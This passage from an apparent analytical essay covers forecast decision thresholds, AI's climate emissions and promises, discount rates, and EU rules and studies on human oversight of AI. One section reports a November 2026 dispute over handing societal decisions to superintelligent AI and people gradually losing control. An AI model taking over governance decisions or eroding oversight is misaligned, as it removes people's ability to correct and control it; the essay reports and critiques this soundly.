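Even a perfectly calibrated forecast does not tell a city when to issue a warning. Forecasters use the cost-loss rule for this. Let *C* be the cost of acting, which the city pays whether or not the heat arrives, and *L* the loss that acting prevents if it does. When the probability of extreme heat is *p*, acting prevents an average loss of *p* × *L*. The city should act if this is more than *C*, which is the same as

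*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a city can spend $400,000 on opening cool rooms and visiting older people who live alone. Officials expect this to prevent four deaths if the temperature passes 40°C, and none if it does not. The forecast gives the probability of passing 40°C, which they can use to calculate the expected cost per death prevented.

| Chance of passing 40°C | Deaths prevented on average | Cost per death prevented |
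|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | $500,000 |
| 10% | 0.4 | $1 million |
| 5% | 0.2 | $2 million |
| 1% | 0.04 | $10 million |

For a city that would spend up to $2 million to prevent a death, *L* is $8 million and it should act whenever the chance is above 5%. For a city that would spend only $500,000, *L* is $2 million and the threshold is 20%. This is an example of inductive risk, because at a 10% chance the first city opens its cool rooms and the second does not, although both have the same forecast and trust it equally.

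Acting on a forecast can do harm that the budget doesn't include. If the plan includes stopping outdoor work, labourers may lose a day's pay to protect other people. Residents may also ignore the next warning after several false alarms. People have to decide how much each of these harms counts. If a system sends out warnings automatically, someone has already chosen a threshold, and with it a ratio of *C* to *L*, perhaps without asking the labourers or the older residents.

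If forecasters publish the probability, a school could cancel a sports day at 10%, while a power company might wait for 40% before bringing in extra crews.

The rule also helps explain how an ensemble's errors affect the city's decision. When no member passes 40°C, the estimated chance is zero, and the city will not act however much it values a life. Smaller errors matter when the estimate is near the threshold. Wessel and colleagues found that, three days ahead, records were 1.48 times as common as the uncorrected physics ensemble predicted. If two of its 50 members pass the record, the estimated chance is 4%, and a city with a 5% threshold does nothing. Multiplying by 1.48 gives almost 6%, so the city should have acted. The statistical correction erred the other way, with records only 0.72 times as common as predicted. Records were 0.97 times as common as the AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2,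 predicted. These averages may not hold for every forecast, but they are a strong argument for using the AI ensemble when a heat warning depends on a probability.

### Keeping an independent check

Mukunda warns that weather services are starting to retire their physics-based systems because AI does the same work more cheaply on ordinary days. He compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had replaced older, judgement-based methods with a risk model that failed when the housing market changed in a new way. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but his column gives no example of a service that has switched off its physics model. In June 2026 NOAA was planning to update its own in October.

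A less accurate model can still be worth running if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI model typically misses a storm's position by 60 miles and a physics model by 80, counting only errors to the left or right of the track. Forecasters can average the two, giving more weight to the AI model. The table shows the smallest typical error they can achieve this way. A correlation of 0 means that the models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together.

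| Correlation between the errors | Best weight for the physics model | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 48 miles |
| 0.5 | 23% | 58 miles |
| 0.75 | 0% | 60 miles |

If an AI model's typical error is 60, a physics model's is 80, and their errors are unrelated, adding the physics model to the forecast cuts the typical error by a fifth. Adding it no longer helps once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.75, the ratio of 60 to 80. As the AI model improves, that ratio falls, so the physics model's errors must be less correlated with the AI model's for it to be worth including.

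Hogsett said that physics-based and AI models are highly complementary because their errors differ. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data. Running a second AI model is therefore a poor substitute for running a physics-based one. But a bad starting snapshot can cause errors in both AI and physics-based forecasts, so the two are not fully independent.

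A backup model can make a forecast worse. The physics ensembles forecast Isaias poorly, and a forecaster who averaged their output with DeepMind's would have been less accurate than DeepMind alone. Disagreement between models is still a useful prompt to check the latest observations, provided the forecaster does not assume the older model is right. Physics models are also worth keeping because most AI models still need them for training data and starting snapshots. Not every country has to run a physics model, however. Countries that could never afford a supercomputer can now run an AI forecast and compare it with output from a shared centre.

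Observations are the most important thing to protect. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft supply the starting data for both kinds of model, and forecasters also use observations to check which was right. Between 2021 and 2025, the Center's track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect. Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because aircraft and other instruments were gathering more data at those times. Cutting observations to save money would make forecasts worse and make the decline harder to notice.

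How much human forecasters add depends on the task. They have little reason to think they can improve DeepMind's average track forecast by instinct, and based on the 2026 figures they should usually stay close to it unless they have a specific reason not to. Their record is better for storms that strengthen suddenly. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models available at the time, although AI models were only starting to be used. In 2025, DeepMind's ensemble was the best guide to rapid intensification two or three days ahead but performed poorly at shorter range, when forecasters can use fresh observations of the storm.

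Asked whether AI would replace forecasters, Hogsett gave a "resounding 'no'", because experts must keep judging new tools and explaining risks to the public. That is a good reason to employ forecasters, but it does not ensure that they keep the skill to judge. Snellman's warning applies more strongly when the model is usually better than the forecasters. For some storms, the Center could ask forecasters to write their own forecast before they see the AI's, then score both along with the official one. If the unaided forecasts got worse from year to year, that would be a sign of deskilling. Comparing the AI's forecast with the official one would show which of the forecasters' changes had helped.

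## Proposals to let AI solve climate change

A good heat forecast helps a city protect people from hot weather, but it doesn't slow global warming. Some technology leaders hope AI will do that too. At a summit in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organised to do it". Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that Schmidt thought better batteries and power lines could reduce the environmental impact of data centres, but that AI's "enormous needs" would swamp such gains.

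A month earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published an essay about a future of "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy". According to Project Syndicate, the triumphs he expected included "fixing the climate" and a space colony.

Neither of them said that AI should set climate policy. "Solving the problem" could mean very different jobs for AI, such as inventing a cheaper battery, running a power grid with less waste, or deciding how fast a country closes its coal plants.

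The scientist and author Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. People who invest in AI gain from fewer limits on data centres whether or not AI helps the climate. Schmidt's argument could still be right, but its assumptions need checking against the numbers.

### What AI emits and what it might save

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, when they will account for around 3% of world demand. These totals include work unrelated to AI. Electricity use by AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025.

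The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. The agency expects them to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 1% of today's total. So Schmidt was wrong to suggest that AI's energy needs will overwhelm other efforts to cut emissions. In 2025, industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more to the growth in electricity use than data centres did, as Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports. The burden can be much heavier locally. Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity, according to Project Syndicate.

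The projections are uncertain because the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, while people increasingly use AI for more energy-intensive tasks. Generating video or working as an agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. A quarter of that cut would offset the expected emissions of data centres. However, the agency warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that the possible cuts are "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

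Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are more optimistic. They studied power, meat and dairy, and cars, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. New products tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They estimated how much AI could speed up this process for low-carbon products by making them cheaper, more attractive or easier to obtain. For example, AI might find a plant protein that tastes more like meat, or a cheaper battery chemistry for electric cars. They also counted efficiency gains, such as more passengers sharing each electric car.

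LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) compares this with the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes that AI might add. Combining the smallest cut with the largest addition still leaves a net saving of 1.6 billion tonnes. The IEA's forecast for emissions from all data centres is below even the low end of the range for added emissions.

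The saving is the weak part of this estimate because it depends on how much AI speeds up sales of products such as meat substitutes, and most of that speed-up has yet to happen. Stern and colleagues also left out AI's effect on polluting activities, such as when it helps an oil company find more oil, and rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. In one of the IEA's examples of a rebound effect, self-driving cars draw passengers away from public transport.

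AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. In its newer analysis, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use in 2035, but that growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4%. These percentages are measured against slightly different totals, but they are close enough that the extra demand could cancel the saving. The agency expects energy policy and energy technology to matter far more than either effect.

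### What AI has delivered so far

AI already saves some energy at individual sites. The IEA reports that AI control of heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10%, and that better routes and driving can make vehicles 5–10% more efficient. Other commonly cited successes are weaker evidence of lower emissions. Stern and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's finding that AI could raise the economic value of wind power by 20%, which is a financial gain. They also mention an Amazon system that chooses packaging. Together with other packaging changes, it helped to avoid over three million tonnes of material.

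In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the analyst Joshi (2026) checked 154 claims that AI benefits the climate, made by companies and by institutions including the IEA. Only 26% cited academic papers and 36% cited no evidence, according to CAAD's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate*. Joshi found no case of a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT leading to substantial, verifiable cuts in emissions. Environmental groups commissioned the review, and a claim with no citation can still be true. But companies that sell AI have a strong reason to publish any well-measured saving, so the lack of examples is some evidence that they don't have one.

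Sterman and Turliuk (2026) argue that AI is creating a "carbon debt", because its emissions are rising now while its savings will take time. Suppose data centres' emissions rise steadily from 180 million tonnes in 2025 to 350 million in 2035 and then level off, and that all of the IEA's potential savings begin in 2035. By then, data centres would have emitted about 2.6 billion tonnes, which the savings would offset in about two and a half years. If AI achieved only a quarter of the savings, it would offset each year's new emissions but never the 2.6 billion tonnes already emitted. Sterman and Turliuk add that offsetting emissions later does not undo the harm, since the extra warming lasts for decades to millennia.

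### Whether anyone would use a better technology

If the world is too disorganised to use the clean technology it has, it may also fail to use whatever AI invents. The physicist Hansson, in *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, argues that people have known the solutions for decades, including phasing out fossil fuels and reversing deforestation, and that short-term profit stands in the way. The use of AI faces obstacles too, and energy companies told the IEA that the biggest barrier to using it more was a lack of digital skills.

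Hansson overstates how complete the existing solutions are. Stern and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The IEA lowered that share to about 35% in 2023, but that still leaves a lot for AI to help develop.

Schmidt's defenders also have a good reply that cheaper technology makes emissions cuts easier politically. A government that has to raise fuel bills to cut emissions will meet more opposition than one whose voters save money by putting solar panels on their roofs. Solar power is the best example. In 2025, for the first time, it contributed more than any other source to the growth in the world's energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

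Events in 2026 support this reply. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the UN climate talks in November failed to adopt a goal for electrification. But many countries were already switching to electricity because the Hormuz crisis had made imported oil and gas look unsafe. An affordable alternative was enough for them to switch without a global climate agreement. Global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025.

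But solar power needed government support as well as invention to become cheap. Germany guaranteed high prices to people who installed panels when they were still expensive, China supported its manufacturers, and costs fell as factories produced more. Cheap panels have not been enough, since Evans also reports that the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Some of the remaining work, such as protecting a forest or closing a coal plant that still makes money, does not give consumers a cheaper product.

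The prediction that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" is a poor reason to stop trying, because the world can miss them by a little or a lot. In the IEA's most ambitious scenario, warming reaches 1.7°C and falls back to 1.5°C by 2100. A world that misses this path can still end up at either 2°C or 3°C. Governments can also support AI while limiting its harms, for example by paying for AI research on batteries while taxing data centres' emissions, as Project Syndicate recommends. But such a tax would do little for the climate by itself, because data centres produce only about 0.5% of the emissions from burning fuel.

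### Waiting for a fix

A country that expects AI to provide a cheap solution may put off expensive emissions cuts. Waiting can be rational, but only if the country is very confident in the solution. Suppose it can spend $10 billion now to prevent $30 billion of climate damage. If it waits and AI provides the solution, preventing further damage will cost $1 billion, but $6 billion of damage will already have happened. The expected cost of waiting depends on how likely AI is to provide the solution and on whether the country can still act if it doesn't.

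| If AI does not deliver | Cost of waiting if AI delivers | Cost of waiting if it doesn't | Chance of success needed for waiting to beat acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is too late to act | $7 billion | $30 billion | 87% |
| The country can still spend the $10 billion | $7 billion | $16 billion | 67% |

These figures are invented, and a country that acts now can still use whatever AI later provides. They show why the bet looks worse when delay removes options, for example if a country builds gas plants designed to run for 40 years while it waits.

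Most research on whether promised technologies weaken climate action concerns technologies other than AI. McLaren and Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020) traces international climate policy since 1992. It describes a series of promises, including carbon capture and later the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, each of which made it easier to postpone emissions cuts. The paper makes a persuasive case for this pattern but cannot show what governments would have done without the promises. Some might have found another excuse to delay.

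Experiments on individuals disagree about whether hearing of a technological fix weakens support for other climate action. In a 2017 American study by Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, people who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air tended to feel less threatened by climate change, which in turn reduced their support for policies to cut emissions. But in a study by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz published in 2016, Germans who were told about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere paid for more carbon offsets than people who had not heard about it, perhaps because the idea frightened them. A promise of friendly, invisible AI is less frightening, so its effect may be closer to the American result, but neither experiment tested this.

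Countries are electrifying quickly, and there is little sign so far that they are waiting for AI to solve climate change. The evidence about technology companies is more worrying. Project Syndicate reports that Google's emissions had risen by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres, while both companies promoted AI as a tool for sustainability. Their belief in AI's benefits may have made the extra emissions easier to justify, but they also had strong commercial reasons to build data centres.

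### Why a proof is easier to trust than a policy

By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, including one that Mills calls a "Holy Grail" problem, which Anthropic solved. It is reasonable to expect similar systems to help with the physics and chemistry of clean energy. Marcus objected in 2024 that AI's great scientific promises had not materialised, and doubted that systems which failed at river-crossing puzzles would help with the climate, but the results in mathematics have made that objection out of date.

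Answers in mathematics, however, are unusually easy to check. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A short, well-tested program then checks each step. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it was reliable or whether a person could have found it. People only have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. This avoids the difficulty Bainbridge described of supervising a machine that is better at the job than its supervisor.

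Work on climate change produces answers that are harder to check, to varying degrees.

| What AI provides | How people can test it | How long it takes | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Run a checking program | Usually hours at most | Whether the statement is the one they wanted |
| Tomorrow's electricity demand | Compare it with the meters | A day | How much spare capacity to pay for |
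| A battery material | Make it and measure it | Months or years | Whether it is safe and cheap enough |
| A national climate policy | Estimate what would have happened without it | Decades | Who pays, who benefits and how much the future counts |

Much work can remain after an AI has proposed new battery materials. Stern and colleagues report that a DeepMind system identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which may be useful for storing energy. Chemists still have to find out which ones they can make and whether those work.

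People can partly test climate policies too. Stern and colleagues cite a study that used machine learning to examine about 1,500 policies introduced in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022 and identify those that had cut emissions most. This is a good use of AI, because it gives governments evidence they would struggle to gather by hand. But a policy can cut emissions sharply and still be unfair to the people who pay for it. Such conflicts are part of what makes climate policy a wicked problem in Rittel and Webber's sense, and no checking program can settle them.

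### How much the future counts

Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that this year's emissions will cause $1 trillion of damage in exactly 100 years. It still can't say how much a government should spend now to prevent that damage until somebody chooses a discount rate, the annual percentage by which future costs count for less than present ones. At a rate *r*, damage *D* in *t* years is worth

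*D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

today. At 1.4% a year, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $249 billion. At 4.3%, it is worth about $15 billion. A programme that costs $100 billion and prevents all the damage is therefore an excellent investment at the lower rate and a terrible one at the higher rate, although the forecast is the same.

Respected economists have used both rates. The lower one comes from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, and the higher one is close to the average in the 2016 version of William Nordhaus's climate model. Most of the disagreement concerns a formula named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

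*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

- *δ* (delta) is the rate of pure time preference. It reduces the weight of people's welfare simply because they live later. At zero, a child's suffering in 2126 counts as much as the same suffering today.
- *η* (eta) describes how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody who is twice as rich. If it is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
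- *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, which determines how much richer future people will be.

Growth is mainly a factual question, and AI might forecast it better than economists do. The other two terms are ethical, because no measurement can establish whether people's welfare matters less because they are born later, or how much a rich society should give up for a poor one. The table shows how each term affects the value of the $1 trillion, with discount rates rounded to one decimal place.

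| Assumptions | *δ* | *η* | *g* | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus's 2016 model (approximate) | 1.5% | 1.45 | 1.9% | 4.3% | $15 billion |
| Nordhaus's, with Stern's time preference | 0.1% | 1.45 | 1.9% | 2.9% | $57 billion |
| Stern's, with faster growth | 0.1% | 1 | 3% | 3.1% | $47 billion |

Stern included a time preference of 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. Using that figure instead of Nordhaus's 1.5% gives the future damage almost four times as much weight.

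Nordhaus would not accept that the choice is purely ethical. He set the terms of the discount rate so that it roughly matched the returns people earn on investments. If $15 billion invested at 4.3% would grow to $1 trillion in a century, spending more than $15 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage then seems wasteful, because future people would be better off with the money. This is a serious argument, but it depends on somebody investing the money and passing it on to those who suffer the damage. Market returns also reflect how people trade their own present spending against their own future spending, which is different from what they owe to strangers not yet born. An AI system could measure those returns very precisely, but that would not settle whether they should determine the discount rate.

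In the last row, faster growth cuts the value of preventing the damage by about four-fifths, because the victims will be wealthier and better able to bear it. Oddly, this gives anyone who expects AI to make the world much richer less reason to prevent the damage. This reasoning may be right for the average person in 2126, but average growth does not measure the wealth of a farmer on a flooded coast whose country has not shared in it.

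An AI system that recommends a single carbon tax has to use a discount rate, even if ministers never see it. It could instead calculate the best tax at several rates and show where its advice changes. If a measure is worthwhile at both 1.4% and 4.3%, governments can adopt it without first agreeing on which rate is right.

### The dispute of November 2026

A public argument about whether people should hand such decisions to AI began on 25 November 2026, when Mills reported a view common inside Anthropic. Some employees expected people to let superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any person) take over decisions safely, and thought this would often be the right choice. The company replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

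Rivals had already objected to such a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said people should "have the agency over the future" and, as Castro reports, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered Mills's report the day it appeared, using the same phrase as Altman. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, and called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Amodei's view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, was "mixed". He thought it would save many lives, but accepted that society might need to limit how independently AI builds its successors and slow some uses while people adapt to losing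 jobs. Axios, which published the original report, stood by it.

The executives therefore agree in public that AI should not govern. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports Amodei saying that some competitors "repeat slogans" about human control without changing their products. The challenge is fair, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work unaided. But Mills's first report cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei himself suggested a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using values derived from people. He presented this as one possibility, not a plan, but it is in tension with his denial because deciding who deserves what is much closer to governing than to designing a drug.

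Tasks and governance are hard to separate in work on climate change. Designing a battery is a task and setting a carbon tax is governance, but running a power grid can involve both. When there is too little electricity on a hot evening, the system determines which neighbourhoods lose their air conditioning. An engineer may have written that priority into the software years before, as a technical setting.

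People can also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. A parliament might vote on every climate plan that AI writes, but its members do not decide how much future generations count if neither they nor their advisers can find the discount rate in the plan.

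## Requiring human oversight, and whether it works

Many governments try to keep people in control of AI by requiring human oversight. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that decides who qualifies for public benefits and AI in many medical devices.

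### What Article 14 demands

Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much;
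- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The article calls automatic or excessive reliance "automation bias" and mentions it particularly for systems that advise a person who then decides. It has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

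Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could not comply by appointing a junior doctor who has no power to ignore the software. But many companies point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

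The wording on automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is weak, because being aware of a bias does not stop people from having it. In the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, a warning did not keep people checking. Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch.

### When the rules apply

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it.

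| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act | Deciding who gets public benefits, ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws | Medical devices, such as software that reads scans | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Companies therefore have little guidance on what counts as effective oversight, and nobody can yet say whether Article 14 works.

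The July regulation also loosened some duties. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take steps to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Commission can also limit requirements such as Article 14 for medical devices and some other products, if existing product law protects people at least as well. Companies can generally keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the new rules, as long as they do not significantly change its design.

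### The World Health Organization's guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO), which can only advise governments, first published its guidance on large AI models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, in January 2024. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* lists a 2025 edition. According to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, the guidance warns that automation bias may lead health workers and patients to overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or to improperly hand difficult choices to a model. The guidance also lists the loss of physicians' skills as a risk.

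WHO wants health professionals to keep meaningful oversight of clinical decisions. It also recommends that independent auditors assess large models after release and publish the results. Auditing is more demanding than asking doctors to stay aware of a bias, because it can reveal whether patients are being harmed.

Few governments in WHO's European region are prepared to oversee AI in health. Nearly two-thirds of the countries there use AI in diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy for governing AI in health, according to *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

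### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot. They also make a faulty algorithm look safe, so an agency may adopt one it should have rejected.

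Oversight can then protect the wrong people from blame. Suppose a benefits system wrongly cuts off a disabled man's payments. The vendor can say that its product only made a recommendation, and the agency can say that a trained official approved it. The blame falls on the official, who had two minutes for the case. A WHO policy brief of November 2026 describes a similar problem in health care. According to a summary by Latest Health News, *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), patients may struggle to prove who was at fault, and it is often unclear whether the manufacturer, clinician or hospital is responsible.

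Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to produce evidence that its form of human review works, and the public could examine and reject the plan.

Defenders of oversight can answer that people's ability to correct AI depends on the task and their working conditions. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists dismissed most of the software's warnings and kept false alarms almost unchanged. Reviewers who miss many errors can still stop a system that has clearly broken down or listen to an applicant whose circumstances have changed. In addition to human oversight, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management.

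This is a good reason to keep human oversight, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence. If reviewers do well in one office and badly in another, an agency cannot know how well its own perform without testing them.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed, both separately and together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores).

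| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |

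AI helped people on average, but people using AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from another team's study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

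That is a problem for oversight laws, because an agency has most reason to adopt AI when it outperforms the staff, and giving staff the final say in those cases tends to reduce accuracy. In the hotel example, a manager who gives AI to people working alone would see accuracy rise from 55% to 69%, but one who adds reviewers to an AI already working alone would see it fall from 73% to 69%.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, which were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and the others to people in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. Oversight can also serve purposes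 other than accuracy. A government might make the value judgement that having a person hear each applicant's case is worth a few more mistakes.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and suggest that people might do better if they could learn from their mistakes. A typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never told them which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave people this feedback. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in those conditions, but the evidence is tentative because no study had randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

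The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* seems more positive, since most of the 140 studies it covers report benefits from teaming clinicians with AI. But the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, and they rarely tested accountability or patient safety. The results may also look better because it is easier for a team to outperform an unaided clinician than to outperform whichever of the clinician and the AI does better alone.

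### Which remedies have worked in tests

Making people decide before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance but does not end it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a hospital that adopts one may face pressure to remove it.

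Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, explain why deciding first may not be enough. The AI analyses the case separately, so people still have to work backwards from its conclusion to judge whether it makes sense. The Nigerian health workers, who wrote a full plan first, still struggled to pick out the useful advice.

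Another approach is for the AI to show evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which findings support it and which count against it, but no diagnosis from the AI. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and Sonenberg reported that people given this kind of help made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people given a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to under-rely on it. This is promising, but the AI still chooses the evidence, so a doctor could miss something it leaves out.

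Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining an AI's answers made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Berger and colleagues found that the results depended on feedback. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when people saw explanations but never learned the right answers (*g* = −0.31). Pairs tended to do better when people had both (+0.30), though this estimate rests on only 24 results and its credible interval includes zero. This may be because people can find an explanation convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback helps them tell the difference.

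Seeded errors, known mistakes that an organisation hides among real cases, can keep people alert to rare problems. Airport security uses a similar method when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a target, which also means more false alarms, but did not sharpen their eyesight.

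Training seems to work better when people experience the system failing. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced some of its failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but the researchers cautioned that such training might not fully remove complacency. Instruction alone has worked less well, both in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review and in the trial of physicians trained in AI use in Pakistan.

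Regular practice without AI has a precedent in aviation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

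The study did not randomly assign pilots to different amounts of practice, so it cannot show how much they need. But it suggests that people should practise the whole judgement. For an endoscopist, that would mean regularly searching for growths without the software, because steering the camera while the software searches would preserve only part of the skill. The colonoscopy and breast screening studies did not test whether scheduled sessions without AI would prevent deskilling.

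### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

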